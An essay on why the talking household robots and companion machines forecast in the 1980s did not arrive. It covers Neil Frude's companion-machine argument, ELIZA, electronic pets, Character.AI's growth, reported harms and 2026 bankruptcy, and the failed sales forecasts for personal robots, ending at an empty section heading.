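# Why the humanlike robots and companion machines predicted in the 1980s did not arrive, and what that says about AI timelines

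## What people in the 1980s pictured when they pictured a robot

In the early 1980s, many journalists, robot makers and children's writers expected that within ten or twenty years ordinary households would own machines that talked, kept people company and did the housework. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expected much the same. Instead, companies sold small mobile robots for the home, which they called "personal robots", that could do very little. Software that people talk to as a friend came about three decades late, and companies have only now begun to sell robots for general housework.

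People who follow AI publish timelines, which are forecasts of the date by which some capability will exist. Often the capability is human-level AI, a machine able to do about the full range of mental work that a person can do. The missed robot forecasts of the 1980s might be a reason to distrust these timelines, or they might concern a different sort of machine. To tell which, we have to know what the earlier forecasters and their readers had in mind, and the word "robot" makes that harder to work out.

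Brian Toren, a systems engineer at the computer maker Sperry Univac, drew up a timeline for *Robots*, a 1983 special issue of the American design magazine *Design Quarterly*. He expected robots with three-dimensional vision and complete mobility by 1987. The "domestic help robot" and the "companion robot" would arrive between 1990 and 2000, and an intelligent robot that could reprogram itself would arrive after 2000.

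### Three things under one word

Toren listed the helper, the companion and the intelligent machine separately, but most writers combined them. "Robot" could mean a mind that holds a conversation, a body that does chores, or a companion that somebody cares about, and it usually meant a single metal machine that was all three.

Conversation, housework and companionship are different problems. A machine doesn't need arms to hold a conversation, but it does need language and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Washing up requires sight, grip and balance, but not speech. Companionship depends as much on the person as on the machine, and people can grow attached to a machine that does almost nothing to encourage it. *The Robot Revolution* (1980), Friedrich's cover story for TIME, reported that workers at a Ford stamping plant in Chicago threw a get-well party for a broken-down factory robot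 they had named Clyde the Claw.

People in the trade knew that the features of the imagined robot could be sold separately, because they disagreed about which one to sell. *Personal robots*, a May 1984 Christian Science Monitor report on the first International Personal Robot Congress, described two camps. Joseph Engelberger, the president of the robot manufacturer Unimation, wanted an appliance with a useful arm, and dismissed an armless robot as a computer on a cart. Nolan Bushnell, the chairman of the personal-robot company Androbot, wanted an entertainer, and said, "Fun sells. Personality is cheap." Neither was proposing to build a mind. In Design Quarterly, Arthur Harkins, a sociologist at the University of Minnesota, distinguished "appliance" robots from robots that taught themselves new things. An appliance robot might cut the lawn, chat a little and become a valued part of the family,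 but he still considered it an appliance, much like an aircraft on automatic pilot.

Webster's definition of a robot, which Friedrich quoted, began with a machine "in the form of a human being". The Robot Institute of America, a trade group, defined a robot as a reprogrammable manipulator that moves parts and tools through variable motions, which describes an arm bolted to a factory floor. Friedrich added that robot makers were giving very little thought to machines that looked or acted human. When the industry announced that robots had arrived, this was true of arms, but the design writer Michael Webb believed that most of the public still pictured a machine-man with superhuman powers, as he wrote in Design Quarterly.

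The idea of a single robot that does chores and keeps people company lasted beyond the 1980s. Pew Research Center (2017) asked Americans about a future "robot caregiver" for the elderly that would help with household chores, dispense medication, hold conversations and serve as a companion for people living alone, so a respondent who liked the idea could have been thinking of any of these functions.

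### What existed around 1980

Nearly all working robots were arms. Friedrich counted more than 3,000 in the United States, about the same number in Western Europe and about 10,000 in Japan. They welded car bodies, sprayed paint and fed furnaces. *Industrial Robots* (Breskin, 1983), an article for Esquire, called most of them "blind and insensate". The exceptions could see only in a narrow sense. One system that drew crowds at a trade show in November 1980 could tell nine objects apart. It pointed a black-and-white camera at objects against a brightly lit background, measured features such as perimeter and area, and compared the measurements with stored descriptions. Engelberger told The Christian Science Monitor that a person could feel what an industrial robot's work was like by smearing petroleum jelly on a pair of glasses, tying one hand behind their back, putting a mitten on the other,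 and trying to assemble something with chopsticks.

People thought kitchen robots were close partly because factory robots made financial sense and partly because they could be reprogrammed. By Friedrich's figures, a typical robot cost $4.80 an hour to buy and run, against $15 to $20 for many of the workers it could replace, and sales were rising fast. An engineer could also give a robot arm a new job in a few minutes, whereas a bottle-capping machine could only cap bottles. Friedrich wrote that the owners of one Italian machine, which was then assembling compressor valves, could set it to assembling television sets or, "theoretically, just about anything". On that view, the hardware for washing dishes more or less existed already, and only the program was missing. A manufacturing engineers' society and the University of Michigan forecast that robots would approach human ability in assembly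 work by 1990.

Friedrich's December 1980 article in TIME included both the confident forecast and a reason to doubt it. It quoted an unnamed expert in Washington who thought a home robot would have to be 100 times more complicated than a factory robot, at a tenth of the cost.

The rapid spread of home computers also encouraged robot makers. Baer's mid-1980s paper, *Information Technologies in the Home*, gave market estimates of 144,000 machines sold in America in 1980 and a running total of about 12.4 million by the end of 1984. Makers of personal robots thought they were where computer makers had been seven years earlier, and they told The Christian Science Monitor that the necessary parts all existed and only had to be integrated. The comparison was weaker than it looked, because a home computer was useful as soon as it could run a game or a budget program, while a robot also had to move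 around furniture. Baer, who was more careful than most, thought a vacuuming robot "not too farfetched" for the 1990s, but only if sensors became much better and much cheaper. Personal robots were still rare. The Christian Science Monitor's *Putting a personal robot to work around the house*, from April 1984, cited one consultant's estimate of about 4,000 in American homes.

Some programs, called expert systems, also seemed to think. They applied hand-written rules, taken from specialists in a narrow field, to particular cases. Their builders would interview a physician, for example, write down what the physician did as a long list of rules like "if these symptoms, then suspect this disease", and have the computer work through the list. Webb wrote in Design Quarterly, without using the term "expert system", that computers could diagnose a disease or predict the outcome of a legal case by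 mechanically analyzing expertise that people had fed into them. Webb added that they could not learn or reason by analogy.

These programs could already do part of a doctor's work, which made a small child's abilities seem easy to build by comparison. Ichiro Kato, an engineer at Waseda University in Japan, described robots by mental age. He told Friedrich that a robot his university had built seven years earlier, which could see, hear and carry out spoken instructions, "had the mentality of a child 1½ years old", and that the next would probably have that of a five-year-old. On that scale, a robot with an adult's mind seemed only a few models away. But Friedrich reported no test behind either age, and a machine that obeys some spoken commands has very little else in common with a toddler. By 1983, Webb wrote, the second robot was still being built and other specialists were sceptical.

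### Where the picture came from

Few members of the public had seen a factory arm, but they knew robots from stories, and by 1980 those robots had become friendly. The older tradition was of hostile robots, as in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which brought the word "robot" into English from the Czech for forced labour and ends in a revolt of the machines. Isaac Asimov's story "Strange Playfellow" (1940) is about Robbie, a robot whose only purpose is to be a small child's companion. One character explains that Robbie "just can't help being faithful and loving and kind" because his makers built him that way. Asimov later generalised this idea of built-in good behaviour into the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule; and it must protect itself unless doing so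 conflicts with either of the others.

It is hard to measure how far fiction shaped real expectations of robots, though people at the time thought the effect was large. A 1984 book for prospective owners, *If I Had a Robot*, credited Asimov's stories with largely determining what everybody in the Western world expected of robots. But in the passage, reprinted in Gizmodo's *If I Had a Robot (1984)*, its author could not say whether Asimov had invented these expectations or written down ones that people already held. He considered the robots of *Star Wars* to be of the same kind.

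R2-D2 and C-3PO reached a far larger audience from 1977 on. C-3PO is a humanoid robot that talks constantly, while R2-D2 is a squat cylinder that beeps and repairs things. Audiences loved both, but they seem to have come away believing that speech, usefulness and charm go together, even though R2-D2 was useful and charming without speech. Webb wrote in Design Quarterly that C-3PO and its kind embodied a popular fantasy, the uncomplaining slave that never breaks down, brings breakfast in bed, washes up and then does tricks. The robot trade used C-3PO as a milestone. The Christian Science Monitor summed up the developers' timetable as a robot pet within a few years, a domestic robot by the end of the decade, and something like C-3PO after 2000. Jean-Michel Gabet, a marketing consultant, told the paper that mythology had "presold" the robot. Buyers had to learn what a computer was for, but they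 already knew what a robot should do. Gabet recognized that the technology could not yet meet those expectations.

The most concrete version appeared in a children's book, Neil Ardley's *Tomorrow's Home* (1981), which describes a morning in the future. The home computer wakes you at the hour you chose, draws the curtains, talks to you and plays music. You summon one of the household's "electronic servants" to bring breakfast in bed or lay out your clothes. The computer then shows you the news and your mail. Smithsonian Magazine's *My Robot Helper of Tomorrow* reproduces the passage along with pictures of a robot carrying a drink to a child in bed and another pouring cereal in the kitchen. Ardley gave the talking and informing to a computer without a body, and the physical chores to robots. Most of what his computer does is now ordinary, including showing mail on a screen, but the robot servants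 did not arrive.

The 1985 National Geographic children's book *Science: It's Changing Your World* told readers that robot waiters would become more and more common, and that robots at home would dust, vacuum and serve breakfast in bed. Its example was Two Panda Deli, a Chinese restaurant in Pasadena, California, which had put two Japanese-built robot waiters to work in 1983. Air & Space Magazine's *The Disco-Blasting Robot Waiters of 1980s Pasadena* describes the owner's experience with the robots, which cost a reported $20,000 each. They dropped food, slurred their words when their batteries ran low and spun in circles when a police radio was in use nearby. They could find a table but stopped if anyone crossed in front of them, and the owner said there was also trouble if a customer moved a chair.

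### What the public expected

Books, press reports and advertising show what writers and sellers presented to the public, but there is little evidence of whether people believed it. Pollsters of the time asked about computers and jobs. A Louis Harris survey, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* in 1980, found that 60 percent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life and that slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy. From 1983 the US National Science Foundation asked whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated, a series that GovAI's *Trend across time* later continued. *Polls of Future Past* (2015), a review of decades of American polls about the future, covers Moon landings, cancer cures and teleporters, but includes no question from the 1980s about a robot in the house. Such a question may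 yet turn up in an archive, but for now the claim that "everybody" expected a robot maid is based on print and film.

The mood of the press is no guide to the missing answer either, because the public has been both too pessimistic and too optimistic about progress. In 1949 only 15 percent of Americans expected a man on the Moon within fifty years, while in 1965 nearly half expected a cure for the common cold within twenty. The nearest thing to a test from the right years is a British survey of more than 2,000 people, conducted in 1983 by the Henley Centre, a forecasting firm. *Cautious public learns the limits of technology* (Braid, 1992) compared their answers with what had happened. They had expected most homes to have a computer by 1992, but fewer than a quarter did. They were too optimistic about a technology that was already on sale, which is not direct evidence about robots.

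Children's own predictions varied. In 1977, an Ohio newspaper printed children's letters about the year 2000. Gizmodo's *What Kids in 1977 Thought the Year 2000 Would Look Like* quotes one that predicted a robot teacher and a robot maid. The predictions in Gizmodo's *First Graders of 1988 Make Predictions for 2000* were mostly banal, and one boy expected his house to have more spider webs.

Later surveys show how much the answers depend on the wording, but they do not fill the gap. Datamation's *Tech in 2010 Lags Many Users’ Hopes* (2010) reports that in a Zogby poll of more than 3,000 American adults, 21 percent thought technology was further along than they had expected for 2010, and 37 percent thought it was on target. The most disappointed group, at 36 percent, were those aged 35 to 54, who had been roughly 5 to 25 in 1980. This is suggestive, but the question covered technology in general,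 and it measured what people remembered expecting, which decades of *Jetsons* jokes may well have influenced.

Other polls measured what people wanted rather than what they expected. *From teleportation to robot servants* (Caumont and Smith, 2014) reported that 8 percent of Americans aged 30 to 49 named a robot servant as the futuristic invention they would most like to own. In a 2018 survey of 2,021 internet users by Brookings, a Washington research institute, 52 percent thought it likely that robots would be able to do most human activities within thirty years. Only 20 percent of the same group were interested in a robot to help clean their home, and 42 percent would pay no more than $250 for one that did routine chores. People can expect household robots without wanting them, or the reverse, and enthusiastic magazine copy from 1983 does not distinguish between the two.

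Asking people in the 1980s when robots would commonly do the housework would have settled the matter. European pollsters asked the public that question in 2012, and TheJournal.ie reported the result under the headline *Average European believes robot housework still over 20 years away*.

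## The forecast that people would befriend machines

Most of the writers who promised robot friends took it for granted that people would want them. Neil Frude, a lecturer in clinical psychology at University College, Cardiff, tried to explain why they would. He made his argument in "Animistics", an article in the July 1980 issue of Personal Computer World, a British magazine for computer hobbyists, and expanded it into a book, *The Intimate Machine* (1983). He argued that a companion machine, meaning a machine that serves as somebody's friend or company, did not need an artificial mind as long as it was appealing enough for people to treat it as if it had one.

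### Frude's reasoning

Frude started from loneliness. People told social scientists that they valued their relationships most, ahead of wealth and health, and the happiest people had several close friends. Single, widowed and divorced people were at higher risk of depression, suicide and alcoholism. Some isolated people got part of what they were missing from dogs and cats, or even from budgies and tortoises. If a tortoise can be company despite doing so little, the owner must be supplying most of the relationship.

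Psychologists call this animism, the human tendency to treat lifeless things as alive and feeling. Frude also applied the term to people who read human qualities into their pets. His main evidence came from the psychologist Albert Michotte, who in the 1940s built a device that showed people two shapes moving together and colliding. Viewers often said that one shape had pushed the other "deliberately" or "viciously". Frude argued that adults in rich countries are prone to animism too but are embarrassed by it, whereas anthropologists had thought of it as a trait of children and of what they called primitive peoples. An American company had recently done well by selling executives a "Pet Rock", a stone in expensive packaging with feeding instructions.

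Computers were already provoking the same response, although nobody had designed them to. The American psychologists Karl Scheibe and Margaret Erwin tape-recorded people playing games with a small computer. The players called it "it", "you", "he" and "Fred", and often swore at it. Frude thought that a designer who set out to produce such feelings could easily produce far stronger ones. His example was a program that asks for the user's name, thanks the user by name and proposes some fun. A beginner could write it in a few lines, yet he believed it often affected naive users profoundly. The work called for a playwright's skills more than an expert programmer's. Cartoonists could make people feel tender towards a baby rabbit with a few strokes of a pen, and a machine could add warmth, fur and a pleasant voice.

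The obvious objection was that no computer of 1980 could hold a conversation. The best-known attempt was ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA picked key words out of what the user typed and printed prompts to say more about them, or "go on" if it found none. Frude admitted that such programs had a very limited repertoire, but he doubted that ordinary chat was as complicated as it looked. He argued that people also listen for a few key terms and fill in the rest. He expected them to simplify their speech for a machine, as they do for small children, and thought that a mistake in a chat did no practical damage.

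Finally, he argued that market forces would "soon" produce the companion machine, because a great many people were lonely, the components were "lying about us in separate packages", and somebody would get rich by putting them together.

Frude imagined the companion machine as a warm, furry thing that purred in an old lady's lap, told her it loved and needed her, and reminded her to take her tablets. It would remember her likes and dislikes, adapt to her moods, play chess, read the newspaper aloud and call a doctor when she was ill. Some models might be replicas of a dead husband or wife, an idea he found chilling. He didn't expect the machines to walk, and thought the first generation would probably be "relatively sedentary". This was more cautious than the robot industry's promise of a domestic robot by 1990.

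The argument is strong because each claim about people lowers the standard the machine has to meet. If an owner can be content with a tortoise, engineers don't have to build a person, and the objection that computers understand nothing does not refute the forecast.

But almost all of Frude's evidence about machines came from brief encounters. Scheibe and Erwin recorded people playing games, and the novice who sees his own name on the screen has been using the program for a few seconds. Only his evidence about pets covered years of company, and most pets do more than Frude allowed. A cat recognises its owner, finds her in another room and climbs into her lap, and no machine of 1980 could do any of that. A playwright could not supply the part of the design in which the companion gradually learns about its owner's life, because that required memory and understanding. The same issue of the magazine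 carried a review of the Acorn Atom, a new British home computer. The basic version, which cost £150 ready-built, left 512 bytes free for the owner's programs, enough for about 85 words of English.

Frude wrote that "we just don't know" how sophisticated a program would have to be before people enjoyed chatting with it. He still used the word "soon" in his forecast, although its timing depended on the answer.

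### Others who thought the parts were ready

In January 1983, David Tebbutt, a columnist for the trade paper *MicroScope*, returned to Frude's article after thinking about it for more than two years. In *You're Never Alone with a Fluffy Micro*, Tebbutt (1983) judged that a speaking, furry "plastic pal" was nearly within reach "with technology that exists today". He thought that a computer could certainly show better interactive skills than a cat or a tortoise, and that ELIZA proved a user could become lost in conversation with a computer.

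Washington Monthly's *The Heart of a New Machine* (1983) also assumed that small talk is simple. It argued that perhaps 90 percent of what people regularly say to each other, even husbands and wives, is as flat as "wait a second" or "I'm over here", so the illusion of human contact would be nearly complete once owners could speak to a computer and get an original response. This may well be right about marriage, but it doesn't show that such conversation is easy to program. Although "I'm over here" is easy to say, a sensible answer depends on knowing who is speaking, where they are and why they might want to be found.

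The publisher's description of Frude's book made stronger claims than the article, calling the outcome "inevitable" and saying that intelligent conversation with machines would soon be possible. None of these writers named a year.

### The geriatric robot

Also in 1983, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded two AI software companies, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about a Japanese project to build reasoning computers. One passage describes a "geriatric robot" that bathes old people, feeds them and wheels them out into the sun. Feigenbaum and McCorduck write that its best feature is that it listens. It asks to hear again how wonderful or dreadful a person's children are, never tires of the answer, and "means it". They admit that human beings ought to do this work, but say that people get bored and greedy.

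Weizenbaum quoted the passage at length in a hostile review for The New York Review of Books that October. He objected that somebody would have to program such a robot to lie systematically to old people by telling them it enjoyed their stories. He thought the robot and the mechanical doctor, another of the book's proposals, belonged to a larger scheme in which people would hardly need to meet. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had defended the doctor by citing English studies in which many patients were more comfortable and more candid with a computer terminal than with a physician.

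Weizenbaum agreed that many patients preferred computers to doctors and that schoolchildren preferred them to teachers, but he wanted to know what was wrong with the doctors and teachers. He was much more sceptical about the machines, and considered the Japanese project's prospects of full success "very dim" if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. But a robot can pretend to listen without understanding anything, so he saw the danger in how willingly people would accept the pretence.

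In a recording that the podcast 99% Invisible later used, Weizenbaum described asking his secretary to try ELIZA while he looked over her shoulder to check that it was working. After two or three exchanges, she turned round and asked him to leave the room. Other people told the program intimate details of their lives, and some, according to Tebbutt, begged for time with it. These reactions appalled Weizenbaum, but they are the best early evidence for Frude's view of people.

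Feigenbaum and McCorduck answered Weizenbaum in an exchange of letters that December. They called the geriatric robot "an obvious sendup" and joked that all work on it had "tottered to a halt" so that they could build him an expert system for recognising jokes. Weizenbaum replied that this didn't help, because he believed that even a machine invented as a joke "can (and will) be created", and that this one fitted naturally into the world described in the rest of the book.

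Scoring the geriatric robot as a failed prediction would be unfair, because its inventors disowned it and the passage Weizenbaum quoted gives no date. The line about greedy human carers does read like satire, but a reader could easily have missed the joke. The book recommended other devices in much the same tone, including a newspaper that would watch its reader and learn what made him laugh. The plainest forecast in the exchange came from Weizenbaum, who expected and dreaded that somebody would build the robot.

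### Electronic pets

Toy makers were the first to test Frude's idea on a mass market, in the late 1990s. The Japanese company Bandai launched the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped keyring gadget, in 1996. Its screen shows a creature made of a few dots that beeps when it is hungry and dies if its owner neglects it. Furby, a furry talking toy from 1998, starts out speaking an invented language and switches to English over time on a built-in schedule, so a child seems to be teaching it. Both sold in the tens of millions. Sony's robot dog Aibo, released in 1999, could walk and chase a ball, but it cost far more than a toy and sold far fewer units. Some Japanese owners later held Buddhist funerals for Aibos that nobody could repair.

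Frude's view of people was more accurate than his view of the technology. Children worried about their Tamagotchis at school even though the devices did almost nothing. The Tamagotchi worked by demanding care, and in 1980 Frude had listed the chance to look after something among the attractions of a companion machine. The toys had the fur, voices and charm he had asked for, but none could remember or discuss what its owner had said the day before.

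In an interview with the education researcher Petar Jandrić, *The Intimate Machine – 30 years on* (Frude and Jandrić, 2015), Frude admitted that he had been too optimistic about technology in the 1980s, but he kept his main thesis that people would eventually form close and beneficial relationships with artificial companions. He said that a successful companion needs animism, artistry and artificial intelligence, and that the electronic pets had not become more sophisticated because AI was the weakest of the three. He still thought that simple programs could make a strong impression in skilful hands, and he cited the characters in computer-animated films as a sign of what artistry could do.

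This is a bigger concession than it seems. Frude's argument was attractive in 1980 because it hardly depended on AI. He expected animism and good writing to make up for a stupid machine. If AI was the weak link, they had not made up for it, at least not for longer than a craze lasts. The thesis is also weaker for relying on the word "eventually", since no date can ever count against it. If the interview had been the last word, a sceptic could reasonably have grouped Frude with the makers of personal robots.

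Frude had good evidence from experiments, pets and ELIZA that people would respond to a machine as if it were somebody, and this was already true when he claimed it. But his claim that engineers could soon build a machine worth responding to for years rested on little more than the existence of speech chips and a feeling that chat was easy. He knew a great deal about how people respond to machines, and he seems to have carried that confidence over to what engineers could build.

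### Companions that can talk

In the early 2020s, large language models supplied what had been missing. These programs learn how to continue a conversation from enormous amounts of text. Character.AI, a service that opened in 2022, let users talk to invented characters, imitations of celebrities and figures from Japanese animation, or create characters of their own. Frude gave no year, so his error can't be measured exactly. If "soon" in 1980 meant within about ten years, he was about three decades early.

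Frude was also wrong about the form companions would take. He wanted them to have soft skin or fur and a suitable body temperature, and he insisted above all that they should not look like computers or have screens. Most of the companions people now use are text on a screen. This error strengthens his psychological argument, because people needed even less persuading than he had supposed. The machine had to be able to converse, but it did not need a body.

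Estimates of how many people use chatbots for company depend on how the question is worded, and the best figures cover American teenagers. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* gives the main result of a 2025 survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, which rates media for families. The survey defined AI companions broadly. According to slides by Robb, a researcher at the organisation, the definition included tools for chatting about your day, talking through feelings or role-playing with fictional characters, but excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions.

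Far fewer respondents were looking for a friend. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025) reports that 33 percent used companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that included practising conversation as well as friendship and romance. Almost half saw them mainly as tools or programs. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64 percent of American teenagers use chatbots of any kind. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports from the same research that 16 percent used AI for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. The figure most relevant to Frude's forecast is therefore probably nearer one teenager in eight than three in four. That is still a very large number of people, given that this kind of product could barely hold a conversation when they were in primary school.

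Most teenagers who use AI companions have not swapped their friends for them. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) cites the Common Sense survey, in which 80 percent of companion users spend more time with real friends than with AI companions, and 67 percent find talking to AI less satisfying than talking to people. Frude had expected companion machines to do many of the jobs of pets and acquaintances "more than adequately", and perhaps some of the jobs of intimates. Teenagers are an odd group to test that on, though, because they spend their weekdays among hundreds of people their own age, whereas Frude was thinking of isolated old people who might have nobody else to talk to.

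Use is also still spreading to younger children. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that 86 percent use AI, nearly a quarter of them every day. *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026) reports from the same survey that 20 percent of young users, and 42 percent of daily users, would find it hard to stay away from AI. These figures are weak evidence of affection because they cover every use of AI, and some pupils may find a chatbot hard to give up because they rely on it for schoolwork.

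### Whether they do people good

Frude expected people to benefit from companion machines as well as use them. He wrote of "an ever-present tonic against boredom and loneliness", and in 2015 he was still discussing clinical uses, along with possible dangers. He reasoned that people with friends are happier and healthier, so a machine that imitates a friend should provide some of the same benefit. But depression can cause isolation as well as result from it, so company may not explain all of the difference between sociable and lonely people. A machine may also keep people occupied without providing whatever makes friends protective.

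Surveys of use can't show whether AI companions replace human support or provide support to people who have none. The 12 percent who turn to AI for emotional support could include teenagers who would otherwise have had no one, and others who would otherwise have talked to a parent. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without a companion over a long period, preferably assigning the companions at random.

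More has been reported about harm, although much of it comes from individual cases. Axios notes that 34 percent of teenage users in the 2025 survey had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Common Sense Media warned that the other 66 percent were not necessarily safe, since teenagers may not recognise a worrying conversation as one. The gravest cases are suicides. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in 2024 after a breakdown. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the breakdown as closely tied to his relationship with a Character.AI character. Several families sued the company, claiming that its service had led their children to harm or kill themselves, and it settled multiple lawsuits early in 2026. A settlement doesn't establish what caused a death. These cases can't show how common such harm is,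 but they make it hard to argue that people's feelings for these programs are only a game.

In November 2025, after the first lawsuits, Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat. Robb describes Character.AI as the most popular companion platform among teenagers, so the company was giving up a good part of its audience.

### The sale of Character.AI

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It told the court that it had a "large and engaged user base" after four years in operation, but that high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators had left it unable to bring in enough cash, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler (2026) reported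 in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the bankruptcy papers also show the company was still losing money heavily.

Frude expected companies to profit from loneliness. "There is, after all, a lot of money to be made," he wrote. Character.AI attracted users but did not make a profit. State attorneys general put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. A service on that scale is expensive to run, and the attachment that keeps people coming back also exposes the company to lawsuits when something goes wrong. Frude had foreseen effects on the "social order", but his commercial argument left out the cost of being responsible for them. Koebler's headline extends the lesson to AI in general, but one company with an unusual number of lawsuits is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Many people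 also now seek companionship from general-purpose chatbots, whose makers can fund those conversations with revenue from other business.

The company announced the results of the auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, bid more than $32 million for the platform. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain claims that Character.AI holds. The court will hold a hearing on December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete both sales around the end of the month. Smirks and Pangs will receive adult users' chat histories so that those users can keep talking to the same characters, but it will not receive the accounts of users under 18.

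## The forecast of a robot in every home

Frude gave no date for the companion machine, but the people who sold personal robots and their consultants gave years, prices and numbers of machines, so their forecasts are much easier to score.

### A date from 1964

Experts predicted when household robots would arrive long before anyone sold one. In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, ran an early Delphi study, polling experts in several rounds and showing them the group's answers between rounds. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) presents the results. Eighty-two people took part, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

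Members of the panel on automation proposed developments and estimated how likely each was to arrive in various periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which each member gave a development an even chance of arriving, then took the median of those years. The median for widespread help from robots was 1988.

The 1988 forecast covered more than household robots. The panel had to judge "robot services for refuse collection, as household slaves, as sewer inspectors, etc." as a single item, so an expert who expected sewer robots but doubted household ones could have given the same year as an expert who thought the opposite. One participant objected that people who agreed about the technology might still give very different answers because they read the questions differently. Gordon and Helmer's own picture of the year 2000 included "many menial robot services", but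 they named household robots only among the things that might exist by 2100.

The experts probably also disagreed a good deal about the date. Across the whole study, the middle half of the answers typically spanned about as many years as the wait until the median date, and the median fell about a third of the way through that span. For a median date 24 years ahead, the range would be about 1980 to 2004. A quarter of the panel would then have expected to wait until after 2004, and household robot servants had still not arrived by that year.

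Bauman (2020) looked back at the study for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* and credited the experts with foreseeing artificial organs and automatic translation. The experts underestimated population growth. They expected the world's population to reach 8 billion only around 2100, but it was already 7.8 billion when Bauman wrote.

### The comparison with home computers

The robot makers expected to repeat the very recent boom in home computers. *Robotic, But Lovable* (Ohno, 2018), a history of the first home-robot companies, describes how home computers grew in less than a decade from a single unreliable $400 kit, which shipped months late, into a major industry. Hobbyists had paid a lot of money for computers that did very little. If they did the same for robots, their money would fund better ones.

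Some of the people making this argument had a good record. Bushnell had founded the video-game company Atari before he started Androbot, and in 1983 Inc. magazine thought his robots were likely to succeed. In 1984 Androbot projected sales of $25 million, equal to 10,000 sales of BOB, a $2,500 robot it had not yet released.

J. M. Cabet, chairman of the consulting firm Consultech International, made the most precise forecast. In April 1984 Cabet told The Christian Science Monitor that the number of personal robots in American homes would grow from about 4,000 to between 4 and 5 million by 1990, which would put one in about 5 percent of households. Robots then cost about $1,700 to $4,500, and Cabet expected the basic price to fall to about $1,000 within three years. (The Monitor also printed the name Jean-Michel Gabet, probably for the same consultant.)

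To grow 1,000-fold in six years, from 4,000 to 4 million, the number of robots in American homes would have had to more than triple every year, assuming steady growth. The yearly multiple is about 3.16, or about 3.28 to reach 5 million. At the lower rate, there would have been 40,000 robots in 1986 and 400,000 in 1988, and households would have had to buy about 2.7 million in 1990 alone.

Home computers had spread almost this fast. Baer estimated that 144,000 were sold in 1980 and that total sales had reached about 12.4 million four years later. If nobody had bought one before 1980, the total roughly tripled each year, and any earlier sales would make the true rate lower. Cabet expected robots to spread slightly faster than home computers had during their boom, and for two years longer. That was optimistic but not absurd, if people wanted a robot as much as they had wanted a computer.

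### What the robots could do, and how many sold

Sales fell far short of the forecast. Ohno gives sales of 14,000 for the HERO-1, made by the electronics-kit company Heathkit, 800 for RB Robot's RB5X, 120 for Androbot's Topo I and about 60 for Arctec's Gemini. The total is just under 15,000, less than 0.4 percent of Cabet's lower figure. The list leaves out some other makers and the later versions of Topo, but even ten times as many sales would have been less than 4 percent of that figure.

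Most of them were not in homes. In the Los Angeles Times' *At Home With Robots* (1988), Doug Bonham of Heath put the company's sales at 14,000 for two models combined, so Ohno's figure for the HERO-1 probably includes its larger successor. Universities and vocational training centres had bought most of these robots. A Topo was also used for teaching in 1989, when it helped with programming lessons at a middle school in Anaheim Hills, California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Robots Give Lowdown to Computer Class*.

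The HERO-1, released in 1982, had a speech synthesiser, and most versions had an arm. Its owner typed instructions on a keypad and read the results on a six-character display. In 1984 Heathkit released Hero Jr., a smaller, cheaper version without the arm, for $1,000 ready-built or $599.99 as a kit. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Robots Around Us*, Hero Jr. could find its way along hallways by sonar, play games, sing and act as an alarm clock. In its brochure, Heathkit also promised that the robot would try to stay near people by listening for voices.

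The RB5X stood 23 inches high and weighed less than 25 pounds. It used sonar and bump switches to get around, and owners programmed it in a simple version of BASIC. Joseph Bosworth, the president of RB Robot, told The Christian Science Monitor that it learned from experience and that one robot could teach another by radio. The article reported that personal robots could already seek out dusty areas and vacuum them. But RB Robot's own vacuum attachment never got past a prototype, which the Computer History Museum describes as impractical. A Denver lawyer quoted in the article, who had paid about $1,600 for a household robot, said "It doesn't really help much at this point" but called it great for experimentation and fun.

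Topo looked like a cartoon ghost on wheels. It had no computer of its own and was controlled by radio from an Apple II home computer. It also had no sensors to detect collisions. Androbot made 650 of the first model and sold fewer than a fifth of them. Rick Rowland, a robot collector whom Ohno quotes, recalls that many of the first Topos did not work when they arrived, and that a computer shop in Las Vegas could not sell its only one. BOB, which was supposed to contain three computers, never reached the shops.

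The Gemini, which went on sale in 1985, was far more capable. It was life-size, answered to its name and took spoken commands in a restricted form of English. It stored a map of the house and plugged itself in when its batteries ran low. It could also sing to its own piano accompaniment, recite poetry and connect to CompuServe, an early online service. Arctec charged $8,995 for it and needed to sell 300 in the first year to break even. The company soon cut the price to $6,995 but sold only about sixty assembled robots, and its parent company closed it late in 1986.

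Michael Fowler, an engineer who worked on the Gemini, told Ohno that when people asked what it could do, he would list its abilities and they would scoff, because they wanted something that could clean the house and wash the dishes, clothes and windows.

### New promises for 1991 and 2013

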